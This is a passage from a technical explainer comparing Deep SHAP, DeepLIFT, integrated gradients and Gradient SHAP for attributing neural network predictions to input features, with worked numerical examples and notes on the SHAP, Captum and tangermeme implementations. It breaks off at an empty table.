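For most components, this gives the same result as DeepLIFT. In a weighted sum, each input's Shapley value is its weight times its change, which is DeepLIFT's Linear rule. An activation function has only one input, so that input receives the whole change in the output, which is the Rescale rule. The results differ for components with several inputs that interact, such as the maximum, which is the paper's example.

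Suppose a component outputs the largest of three inputs, 5, 4 and 0, and the reference is 0 for all three. If the first input changes from its reference value before the second does, it raises the maximum from 0 to 5 and the second adds nothing. If the second changes first, it adds 4 and the first adds the remaining 1. The third never adds anything. Averaging over all orders gives Shapley values of (3, 2, 0). The gradient is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the others, so multiplying it by the changes in the inputs gives (5, 0, 0) instead.

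The gradient-based attribution is also unstable. With inputs of 5 and 4.99, it assigns the whole 5 to the first input, but raising the second by 0.02 would shift all of the credit to the second. The Shapley values are 2.505 and 2.495, and the same increase hardly changes them.

Computing Shapley values for the maximum of $M$ inputs by direct enumeration takes on the order of $M2^M$ steps. Lundberg and Lee reduced this to $M^2$ with an algorithm called Max SHAP, which sorts the inputs and calculates how likely each one is to raise the maximum. The submitted version was wrong when the inputs had different references. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of inputs 10 and 6 with references 9 and 0. The second input never affects the maximum because the first is always at least 9, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0, but the algorithm assigned 3 to the second input. The reviewer later wrote that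 the authors had corrected the issues.

The same reviewer's more basic objection was that the paper worked out solutions only for linear components and the maximum, and that the linear one was already in DeepLIFT. A neuron that applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of a thousand inputs is also a component, but computing its exact Shapley values requires evaluating far too many coalitions. Deep SHAP avoids this problem by treating the sum and the ReLU as two components. Each is easy to solve exactly, but combining the solutions introduces an error.

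### Why the combination is not exact

The three-way product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with reference (0, 0, 0), is a simple example of the error. A network might compute it in two steps, first $p=x_1x_2$ and then $p\,x_3$. In the second step, $p$ and $x_3$ both rise from 0 to 1, and the product stays at 0 unless both rise, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. In the first step, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share the rise in $p$ equally. The chain rule multiplies these shares and gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), but the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each.

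Each step is exact on its own, but the second treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the single input $p$, so it cannot represent an order in which $x_3$ is added between them. Two of the six orders have $x_3$ in the middle, and averaging over the other four gives exactly (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). A network that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead would give (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so the attributions depend on how the network groups the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised DeepLIFT for this dependence on implementation, and using exact Shapley values for the components does not remove it.

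Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) prove in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that the combination is exact if all components are linear. They also describe what DeepLIFT's rules do inside one neuron, using a $K$-partition approximation. This sorts the neuron's inputs into $K$ groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's share among its members in proportion to their terms in the weighted sum. Rescale uses one group, while RevealCancel uses two, one for terms above zero and one for terms below.

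Using more groups or a different dividing line can improve the result. For the earlier function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ at (1, 2), where both rules give (1/3, 2/3), splitting at 1.5 instead of 0 would put the two inputs in separate groups and give the exact (1/2, 1/2). But the amount of computation grows exponentially with $K$, and the error from combining neurons would remain even if the values for every neuron were exact.

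### What the 2017 experiments tested

Lundberg and Lee introduced their experiments as an evaluation of Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, but they give little direct evidence about Deep SHAP.

The 52 people who divided the quiz winnings were in effect dividing the maximum of 5, 4 and 0. They preferred the Shapley division, (3, 2, 0), which is a reason to use it for a single maximum operation. But neither that study nor the one on fever and cough involved a neural network. Both used functions simple enough for people to work through in their heads, so neither could reveal errors from combining components.

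The NeurIPS reviewer thought these stories favoured SHAP and suggested a counterexample in which a filter in an image network outputs zero because the image doesn't match its pattern. A person might say no pixel mattered, but Shapley values can be positive for the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative for the rest, even if the image is random noise. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred Rescale to RevealCancel for the same kind of neuron.

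The remaining experiment repeated the DeepLIFT paper's pixel-erasing test on the same digit network, using each method to try to turn 20 random images of an 8 into a 3. The newer version of DeepLIFT, which approximates Shapley values more closely, did better than the original, and the SHAP values also did well. However, Lundberg and Lee computed those values with Kernel SHAP, using 50,000 samples per image, and did not run Deep SHAP as a separate method.

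The methods were also compared on different outputs. The two versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised form of the scores before the softmax, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output, so some of the difference between methods may come from the choice of output. At most, the experiment shows that moving DeepLIFT closer to Shapley values helped on one task, and it does not measure how closely Deep SHAP approximates those values.

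### One average reference or many references

The 2017 paper uses a single reference input, the average $\mathrm{E}[x]$. The SHAP library instead runs DeepLIFT against every row of the background data and averages the attributions.

Chen and colleagues argue that the library's approach is the correct one under the marginal expectation. They rely on a result, also proved by Merrick and Taly, that the Shapley values for a set of references are the average of the Shapley values for each reference alone. Replacing the set with its average is valid for a linear model, but in general the output at the average input differs from the average output.

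With a single average reference, even the total can be wrong. Suppose the background data for the running example were (0, 0) and (4, 4). The outputs are 0 and 3, so the average prediction is 1.5, but the output at the average input (2, 2) is 1. The prediction at (3, 2) is also 1, so the attributions should sum to −0.5, but with (2, 2) as the reference they sum to 0.

For the usual background data, (0, 0) and (0, 4), the Rescale rule works as follows. Recall that $g$ computes the minimum as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, subtracts 1, and applies another ReLU. Against (0, 4), the input of the inner ReLU rises from −4 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/5. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The feature $x_1$ has the multiplier (1 − 1/5) × 1/2 = 0.4 and changes by 3, which gives 1.2. The feature $x_2$ has the multiplier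 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1 and changes by −2, which gives −0.2. The same steps for the other references give:

| Reference | Rescale | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 4) | (1.2, −0.2) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Average over both | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.0) |
| Mean reference (0, 2) | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.0, 0.0) |

It is a coincidence that the mean reference gives the right answer here while the average over references does not, so this example is not evidence against Chen and colleagues. The mean of the second feature is 2, the same as its value in the input, so $x_2$ has not changed and must get zero. If the second background row were (0, 6) instead of (0, 4), the exact Shapley values would still be (1.0, 0.0), since a limit of 6 constrains $x_1$ no more than a limit of 4. But the mean reference would be (0, 3), and Rescale would give (1.125, −0.125).

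The averaging step is exact, but it averages approximations whose errors may not cancel. In this example, Rescale gives $x_2$ too much credit against both references, so the average does too.

To support using many references, Chen and colleagues compared them with a single all-black image. They explained images of black objects, including a horse and an ostrich, using a network that classified 75.56% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With the black reference, the black pixels necessarily received little attribution, because a pixel that equals its reference has no change to explain. With 1,000 random training images as references, they received much more. This is a good reason not to use a black image as the only reference, but the experiment did not test the average image that the 2017 paper proposed.

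### Passing attributions between separate models

Attributions can also be converted into multipliers for components that are not neural networks. Chen and colleagues use this to explain chains of models, in which the output of one model is an input of the next. Their generalised rescale rule works for any components whose attributions sum to the change in their output. It uses DeepLIFT for networks, exact Shapley values for linear models, and TreeSHAP, a fast Shapley method, for models built from decision trees.

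Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score from another company. For one applicant, the score is 50 points above the reference, and the bank attributes 0.2 of its model's output to the score, or 0.004 per point. If the credit company attributes 30 of the 50 points to payment history and 20 to income, these features receive 0.12 and 0.08 of the bank's output. The companies have to use the same reference applicants, but neither has to show the other its model, whereas Permutation SHAP and Kernel SHAP need to run the credit company's model and the bank's model together.

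Chen and colleagues simulated such a chain with data on home-equity loans, using a fraud model, a credit model and a bank model with 22 features in total. They replaced the five features with the largest positive or negative attributions and measured how much the prediction changed. Deep SHAP did about as well as Kernel SHAP and IME, and was several orders of magnitude faster. In another test, a network extracted features from images of digits, and a tree model used them to identify the zeros. Deep SHAP was about ten times faster than the methods that only query the model. When they removed the top 10% of pixels, it matched IME and outperformed Kernel SHAP and LIME.

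These tests show that the attributions identify features the models rely on. They don't measure how close the attributions are to the exact Shapley values, and a method can rank features well while assigning them the wrong values. Chen and colleagues recommend Deep SHAP for debugging and for finding results worth a closer look. They suggest that high-stakes decisions may call for interpretable models or for methods with guarantees, run until they converge.

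### What the library implements

DeepExplainer has separate implementations for TensorFlow and PyTorch. SHAP's documentation describes it as an enhanced version of DeepLIFT and recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, since running time grows in proportion to their number.

In an older copy of SHAP's TensorFlow code, *deep_tf.py*, the explainer makes one copy of the input for each background row, stacks the copies on top of the rows, and runs everything through the network as a single batch. Every operation then has its actual and reference values side by side. During backpropagation, the explainer replaces TensorFlow's gradients with multipliers. It then multiplies the result for each row by the difference between the input and that row, and averages the products over the rows.

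The rules in that copy are:

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Addition, convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation | Ordinary gradient, which is exact for linear steps |
| ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus, exponential | Rescale |
| Product, quotient, minimum or maximum of two varying inputs | Exact Shapley values for the two inputs |
| Softmax | Split into exponentials, a sum and a division |
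| Max pooling | The change goes to the position of the maximum |

The code does not implement RevealCancel, as noted in a comment. For the running example, RevealCancel would give (0.5, 0.5) against (0, 0) and (1.2, −0.2) against (0, 4). The average, (0.85, 0.15), is much closer to the exact answer than Rescale's (0.6, 0.4).

For inputs 5, 4 and 0 with a reference of 0, the max pooling rule gives (5, 0, 0), the answer that the 2017 paper presented Deep SHAP as improving on. The rule for a two-input maximum does follow the paper, so a network that takes the maximum of 5 and 4, then the maximum of that result and 0, gets (3, 2, 0). No comment in the code explains the difference, but the NeurIPS reviewer had warned that Max SHAP would be hard to run on a graphics processor without slowing down backpropagation, especially for max pooling.

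Because the rules apply to individual operations, writing the same function with different operations can change its explanation. If the running example uses TensorFlow's built-in minimum instead of a subtraction and a ReLU, the explainer computes exact Shapley values for the minimum's two inputs. The attributions are (0.5, 0.5) against (0, 0) and (1.25, −0.25) against (0, 4), so the average is (0.875, 0.125).

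This version is still wrong for the reference (0, 4), even though it solves each component exactly. Adding $x_1$ first raises the minimum to 3, and adding $x_2$ then lowers it to 2. Both values are above the threshold of 1, so the second step reduces the output by 1. But the explainer uses a single multiplier of 1/2 for the outer ReLU, based on the whole change from the reference to the input, and applies it to this step too.

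### What the additivity check catches

After computing the attributions, DeepExplainer checks by default that their sum matches the prediction minus the average background prediction. In the older TensorFlow code, it raises an error if the two differ by 0.01 or more.

The check is mainly useful for finding operations without a suitable rule. The list in that copy has no entry for leaky ReLUs or three-dimensional convolutions, for example. In TensorFlow's older graph mode, an operation that isn't on the list keeps its ordinary gradient. This is harmless for a linear operation, but otherwise the attributions usually add up to the wrong total. If a leaky ReLU has a slope of 0.1 below zero, raising its input from −1 to 1 raises its output by 1.1, from −0.1 to 1. The ordinary gradient at 1 gives a contribution of 2, so the check would show a difference of 0.9.

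However, the check only tests the total. Rescale's (0.6, 0.4) passes, and so does (5, 0, 0) for max pooling. The tolerance is also fixed, whatever the scale of the output. A model that predicts house prices in dollars may fail because of rounding, and one that predicts probabilities below 0.001 can pass with entirely wrong attributions.

DeepExplainer fails on some models before it reaches the check. In the PyTorch forum thread *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, a user reports that it stopped with an error on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The cause was an in-place operation, which saves memory by overwriting its input with its output, but DeepExplainer needs both values to compute the multipliers.

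### Attention layers

Attention layers, the main building block of language models, are harder to handle because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. An attention layer multiplies two vectors to score each pair of words, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average a third set of vectors. Ordinary gradients count the change in a product twice, as the example of $x_1x_2$ showed.

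The older SHAP code solves this for products of single numbers by giving each factor its exact Shapley value. It does not solve it for attention, because it applies the same number-by-number formula to a product of two varying matrices, where each entry of the result depends on a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other. It also has no rule for batched matrix products, which attention layers commonly use. The current release may handle more operations, but its documentation for DeepExplainer contains no claim about attention.

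Captum, the PyTorch library, has a more suitable rule in its 2026 source code. For a matrix product $AB$ with reference values $A^0$ and $B^0$, it uses the identity

$$AB-A^0B^0=(A-A^0)\,\frac{B+B^0}{2}+\frac{A+A^0}{2}\,(B-B^0)$$

Each matrix gets the term that contains its own change. Since every entry of $AB$ is a sum of products of two numbers, these shares are the exact Shapley values for a single matrix product. Captum also splits the softmax into simpler steps, as SHAP does. It also handles operations that a model calls as plain functions, which its usual mechanism would miss because it attaches to layer objects.

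With these rules, the attributions for an attention layer can have the right total. But an attention layer multiplies its vectors by weights that are themselves built from products, so it has the same structure as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, for which the chain rule gave (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) instead of equal shares. A language model stacks dozens of such layers, so a correct total is weak evidence that the right words got the credit.

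### Use in genomics

Genomics researchers still use DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP routinely. They train networks to predict, for example, where a protein binds to DNA, and want to know which letters of the sequence drive the prediction. The methods suit this work because the networks are often convolutional, which DeepLIFT's rules handle well, and because the inputs are long.

tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* describes a current implementation, based on Captum's and using the Rescale rule. The most direct alternative is to try every possible single-letter change. For a sequence of 2,000 letters, that takes 6,000 runs of the model, and it misses effects that appear only when several letters change together. With 20 references, tangermeme runs 40 sequences, since it pairs a copy of the input with each reference, and obtains attributions for all 2,000 positions by backpropagation.

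The references are shuffled versions of the sequence being explained, so each sequence has its own background data. The shuffle preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs but breaks up motifs. Comparing the sequence with these references shows what its order of letters adds, given the same overall composition, which is more specific than a comparison with random DNA.

In DNA, each position has four inputs, one per letter, set to 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. If the sequence has an A where the reference has a G, the A input rises by 1 and the G input falls by 1, so the position's contribution is the multiplier for A minus the multiplier for G. If both sequences have the same letter, the contribution is zero, so with only one reference, letters in the middle of an important motif can appear irrelevant. In the tutorial's example, the attributions for two copies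 of a motif became more alike as the number of shuffles grew from 1 to 50, though the later shuffles made less difference.

The tutorial also tests the method on a case with a known answer. It inserts a motif for the AP-1 family of proteins into a random sequence and explains the binding predictions of a network called Beluga. The attributions highlight the motif in explanations of the network's predictions for JunD, a member of that family, and stay low for ETS1, an unrelated protein. This test is easy, but it would expose a serious error in the implementation.

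Like SHAP, tangermeme checks the totals, but it checks them separately for each reference and issues a warning instead of stopping. In the tutorial, the differences are about one millionth or less on a CPU and up to 0.0005 on a GPU. The software treats any layer it doesn't recognise as linear, so if a network has an unusual activation function, this check may be the only sign of a missing rule, which users can then supply.

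## Gradient SHAP, or integrated gradients averaged over background data

Gradient SHAP picks a random background row and a random point on the straight line from that row to the input. It computes the model's gradient at that point, multiplies each feature's component by the feature's input value minus its background value, and averages the products over many draws. The averages converge to expected gradients, which equal the Shapley values for some models but not in general. In the running example, the expected gradients are (0.7, 0.3), while the exact Shapley values are (1.0, 0.0).

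### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the underlying method, integrated gradients, in 2017. It uses a single reference $r$ and moves all features from their reference values to their actual values at the same time, each at a constant rate. The model therefore passes through the inputs $r+\alpha(x-r)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The attribution of feature $i$ is its total change times its average slope along the way:

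$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,r)=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Local accuracy follows from the chain rule. The output changes along the line at the rate $\sum_i(x_i-r_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate gives the total change $f(x)-f(r)$, and each term of the sum integrates to one feature's attribution, so the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(r)$.

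The method gives both features credit at (1, 1) in the saturated network $y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, even though the gradient there is zero. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both partial derivatives are 1 until the halfway point and 0 after it, so each feature gets 1/2.

Integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, because it uses only the slopes of the function, which don't depend on how a network computes it. At (3, 1), DeepLIFT's simpler rule, Rescale, gave different attributions for two networks with the same function, but integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

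Gradient SHAP requires a model with useful gradients. A decision tree's output is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attributions would all be zero even when the prediction changes. ReLU networks have no gradient at their kinks, but the integration path normally crosses a kink at a single point, which doesn't affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the attributions for networks with ReLU and maximum functions match those for smooth approximations of the same networks.

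Integrated gradients can give interchangeable features different attributions if the whole line from the reference to the input runs along a kink. For $\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at (2, 2) with reference (0, 0), the ReLU's input is 0 along the whole line. Software that sets the ReLU's slope at 0 to 0 returns (2, 0). A smooth approximation of the ReLU has a slope of 1/2 there and gives (1, 1).

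### The Aumann–Shapley value

Integrated gradients is known in game theory as the Aumann–Shapley value. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed it in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* for games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually. Economists use it to divide the cost of a shared service among users who demand different amounts.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how integrated gradients extends the ordinary Shapley value. They split the change in every feature into $m$ equal steps, treat each step as a separate player, and compute Shapley values for all the steps. A feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With $m=1$ this is the usual Shapley value, in which a feature jumps from its reference value to its actual value in one step. When $m$ is large, a random order mixes the steps so evenly that all features advance almost in parallel.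 If the function is smooth, the attributions approach integrated gradients.

Take $f=x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0):

| Steps per feature | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The credit of $x_2$ is the average of $x_1^2$ when $x_2$ moves. With one step, $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average of its square is 1/2. With many small steps, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 1/3.

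*OperatorSHAP* (2026) uses this convergence to explain networks that take functions as inputs. It trains its explainer on grids of several resolutions, on the grounds that the Shapley values approach a common limit as the grid gets finer.

### From one reference to many

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extended integrated gradients to a set of references. Averaging the attributions over the background data $B$ involves two averages, one over references and one over points on each line. Both can go into a single expectation:

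$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim B,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\Bigl[(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Gradient SHAP estimates the expectation by drawing $r$ and $\alpha$ together, evaluating the bracketed expression, and averaging over the draws. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommended 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per reference, or 2,000 to 30,000 in total for 100 background rows. Because Gradient SHAP draws a new row each time, it can spread far fewer evaluations over all the rows.

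Erion and colleagues wanted a fast method because they were computing attributions during training. They added a penalty to the training objective for implausible attributions, such as very different values for neighbouring pixels. They cite earlier work in which integrated gradients made training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, one draw per training example was enough, because the random errors averaged out over many training steps.

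In one of their experiments, a network predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. A penalty that encouraged related genes to have similar expected gradients improved the network's predictions, while the same penalty on plain gradients made no significant difference. On CIFAR-10 images, penalizing uneven attributions made a network more robust to noise but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A looser penalty kept most of the accuracy but gave a smaller gain in robustness.

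### Why the attributions only approximately add up

An explanation of a single prediction has no training steps over which to average, so it needs many draws. The running example shows how rough one draw is. At (3, 2), with background data (0, 0) and (0, 4), there are only five possible results:

| Reference | Position α on the line | Probability | Draw for (x1, x2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | below 1/2 | 1/4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
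| (0, 0) | above 1/2 | 1/4 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (0, 4) | below 1/3 | 1/6 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 1/3 to 4/5 | 7/30 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 4) | above 4/5 | 1/10 | (0, −2) | −2 |

The probability-weighted average of the draws is (0.7, 0.3), which sums to 1, as local accuracy requires. But no single draw sums to 1. The sum of a draw is the rate at which the output changes at one point on the line, and only the average of this rate over the whole line equals the total change.

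The sum of one draw has a standard deviation of 1.58, so after 200 draws the total is off by about 0.11 in a typical run. The attribution of $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.09. Reducing the total's standard deviation to 0.01 would take 25,000 draws.

This makes the total more informative than it is for Permutation SHAP or Kernel SHAP, whose totals are correct however few coalitions they evaluate. A wrong total from Gradient SHAP means that the explainer needs more draws. A correct total is weaker evidence that it has enough, because errors in different features can cancel.

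Evenly spaced points can work better than random ones. With ten points per reference, at $\alpha$ = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, the running example takes 20 gradient evaluations and gives (0.75, 0.30), a total of 1.05. With 20 random draws, the total has a standard deviation of 0.35. However, a grid needs several evaluations for every background row, which takes a lot of computation if there are hundreds of rows.

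Erion and colleagues checked convergence on a synthetic dataset by comparing attributions from small numbers of draws with those from 1,000. The attributions changed little beyond 100 to 200 draws. But the data came from a linear function, so a network that learned it well would have nearly constant slopes, and where each draw fell on the line would hardly matter. A network whose slopes vary more is likely to need more draws.

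### The versions in SHAP and Captum

SHAP's GradientExplainer accepts TensorFlow and PyTorch models and uses 200 draws per explanation by default. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of features or background rows, whereas DeepExplainer's running time grows with the size of the background data. GradientExplainer can return variances along with the attributions. For a classifier with many classes, the user can restrict the explanation to the highest-scoring ones. The explainer can also attribute the output to the inputs of an inner layer, which is where Grad-CAM works.

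Another setting, `local_smoothing`, is 0 by default. SHAP's documentation lists smoothing as one of the explainer's random steps, along with choosing a background row and a position on the line, but doesn't define it. The name suggests that it adds random noise to the input, as Captum's version, GradientShap, can do before each draw.

The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which Deng and colleagues describe as averaging the gradients at noisy copies of an input. A deep network's gradient can change sharply between almost identical inputs, and averaging over a small neighbourhood smooths out these changes.

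Noise also changes what the attributions add up to. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and the explainer uses the noisy input both for the line and for the distance from the reference, each draw explains $x+\varepsilon$ instead of $x$. The expected total is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{r\sim B}\bigl[f(r)\bigr]$$

Small symmetric noise doesn't change this total if the function is linear around $x$, but it does at a kink. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0 at both $x=0$ and the reference −1, so there is no change to explain. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the attribution still averages 0.4, and more draws don't remove the difference.

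### The multilinear extension

Even with unlimited draws and no noise, Gradient SHAP generally doesn't return Shapley values. A theorem that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972 shows why. Owen extended a value function $v$ from coalitions, in which each player is either in or out, to every point of a cube. Let player $j$ join with probability $t_j$, independently of the others. The expected value of the resulting coalition is

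$$\tilde v(t)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\;\prod_{j\in S}t_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-t_j)\;v(S)$$

This is the multilinear extension, so called because it is linear in each $t_j$ when the others stay fixed. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the average slope of this function along the cube's main diagonal:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\tilde v}{\partial t_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the slope at a point on the diagonal as

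$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}t^{|S|}(1-t)^{M-1-|S|}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

which is the expected marginal contribution of $i$ when every other player has joined with probability $t$. The integral of $t^{s}(1-t)^{M-1-s}$ from 0 to 1 is $s!\,(M-1-s)!/M!$, exactly the weight of a coalition of size $s$ in the Shapley formula.

This result is easier to see if each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely. If player $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other player has already arrived with probability $t$, so averaging over $t$ is the same as averaging over orders.

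Integrated gradients has the same form with a different function inside. Write the model as $F(t)=f\bigl(r+t\odot(x-r)\bigr)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so that $t_i$ is the fraction of the way feature $i$ has moved from its reference value to its actual value. The slope of $F$ in $t_i$ is $(x_i-r_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

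At the corners of the cube, where every $t_i$ is 0 or 1, $F$ and $\tilde v$ are equal, because both give the model's output with each feature taken from either the input or the reference. They can differ everywhere else. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (3, 2) with reference (0, 0), the output is 2 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so $\tilde v=2t_1t_2$. Both of its slopes on the diagonal are $2t$, which integrate to the Shapley values (1, 1). In contrast, $F=\min(3t_1,2t_2)$. The second term is smaller along the diagonal, so only $x_2$ has a slope, and integrated gradients gives (0, 2).

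### When the two methods agree

*Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that each value function has only one multilinear extension. If the model is multilinear in its inputs, $F$ must therefore be that extension, and integrated gradients returns the exact Shapley values. For example, for the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with reference (0, 0, 0), each slope on the diagonal is $t^2$, which averages to 1/3. Permutation SHAP needs several passes to reach this answer, and Deep SHAP gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) or another unequal split, depending on how the network groups the multiplication.

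The methods also agree for smooth functions of a single feature. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) credits Sun and Sundararajan with noting both cases in 2011. Both methods are linear in the model, so they also agree for sums of such functions, like $x_1^2+x_2x_3$.

Deng and colleagues show where they part by writing the model as a Taylor series around the input, in powers and products of the features' distances from the reference. Both methods give a term with a single feature entirely to that feature. If a term contains several features, the Shapley value gives them equal shares, while integrated gradients divides the term in proportion to the exponents. The same rules apply to a polynomial with a reference of zero, so integrated gradients divides $x_1^2x_2$ in the ratio 2 to 1. Some results for a reference of zero are:

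| Function and input | Integrated gradients | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| x1²·x2 at (1, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| min(x1, x2) at (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |

The difference is awkward for features that can only be 0 or 1, such as the letters in a DNA sequence. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ are identical for all such inputs, so their Shapley values are the same. But integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for the first and (2/3, 1/3) for the second, because it depends on the model's gradients at fractional values, which never occur in use.

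### Which division is better

Sundararajan and Najmi trace the choice between the Shapley value and integrated gradients to a single axiom. For one reference, both methods satisfy linearity and symmetry, give zero to features that the model ignores, and don't depend on a feature's units or zero point. Adding demand monotonicity as a fifth axiom leaves only the Shapley value, while adding proportionality instead leaves only integrated gradients, given some technical conditions.

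Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this for the minimum of two features with reference (0, 0). At (1, 2), the first feature is smaller, so its attribution is the full output of 1. Raising it to 3 increases the output to 2 but reduces its attribution to 0.

Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. For the cube of the sum at (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the output of 216 in the ratio 5 to 1. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, which don't keep this ratio. This is hard to defend if the two features are quantities of the same thing.

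Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on the minimum function at (5, 1) and report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. By their own definition, both values should be 0.5, since neither feature alone raises the minimum above 0. They interpret the negative value as the second feature pulling the minimum down, but that interpretation depends on the incorrect value. Their conclusion that neither method is obviously superior for this function still seems right.

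As with SHAP, the first uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, made in 2017, were wrong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite counterexamples and prove four replacements. One of these shows that integrated gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies linearity, completeness, zero attribution for ignored features, and a monotonicity condition that includes symmetry.

### Equality with the Rescale rule in shallow networks

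Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule look quite different, but they give identical attributions if a network has one layer of nonlinearities and a linear output. Such a network has the form

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i d_ix_i+\sum_j a_j\,h(z_j),\qquad z_j=b_j+\sum_i w_{ji}x_i$$

where $h$ is the nonlinearity and the terms $d_ix_i$ allow for direct connections from the inputs to the output. The slope for feature $i$ is $d_i+\sum_j a_jw_{ji}h'(z_j)$. As the input moves along the line from the reference, each $z_j$ moves at a constant rate from its reference value $z_j^0$ to $z_j^0+\Delta z_j$. The average slope of the nonlinearity is therefore

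$$\int_0^1h'(z_j^0+\alpha\,\Delta z_j)\,d\alpha=\frac{h(z_j^0+\Delta z_j)-h(z_j^0)}{\Delta z_j}$$

The right-hand side is the Rescale multiplier. Substituting it gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\Delta x_i\Bigl(d_i+\sum_j a_j\,w_{ji}\,\frac{\Delta h_j}{\Delta z_j}\Bigr)$$

which is the Rescale attribution of feature $i$. If $\Delta z_j=0$, the slope is constant along the line, and Rescale uses that same slope.

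The minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be written as a network of this kind, $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with one ReLU and a direct connection from $x_1$. At (3, 2) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both give (0, 2). With reference (0, 4), the line from the reference to the input is $(3\alpha,\,4-2\alpha)$, and $x_1$ is the smaller input until $\alpha=0.8$. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_1$ 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and $x_2$ −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is 1/5, so the Rescale rule gives the same values, (1 − 1/5) × 3 = 2.4 and 1/5 × (−2) = −0.4. The exact Shapley values for this reference are (2.5, −0.5).

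The running example subtracts 1 from the minimum and applies a second ReLU. Rescale and integrated gradients still agree on (0, 1) against (0, 0), but they differ against (0, 4). There, the second ReLU blocks the signal only during the first third of the line, while the minimum rises from 0 to 1. During that stretch $x_1$ is the smaller input and causes the whole rise, so integrated gradients subtracts 1 from the contribution of $x_1$ and nothing from that of $x_2$, which leaves (1.4, −0.4). Rescale halves both contributions, to (1.2, −0.2), as if the second ReLU let half of the signal through along the whole line.

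| Reference | Rescale (Deep SHAP) | Integrated gradients (Gradient SHAP) | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
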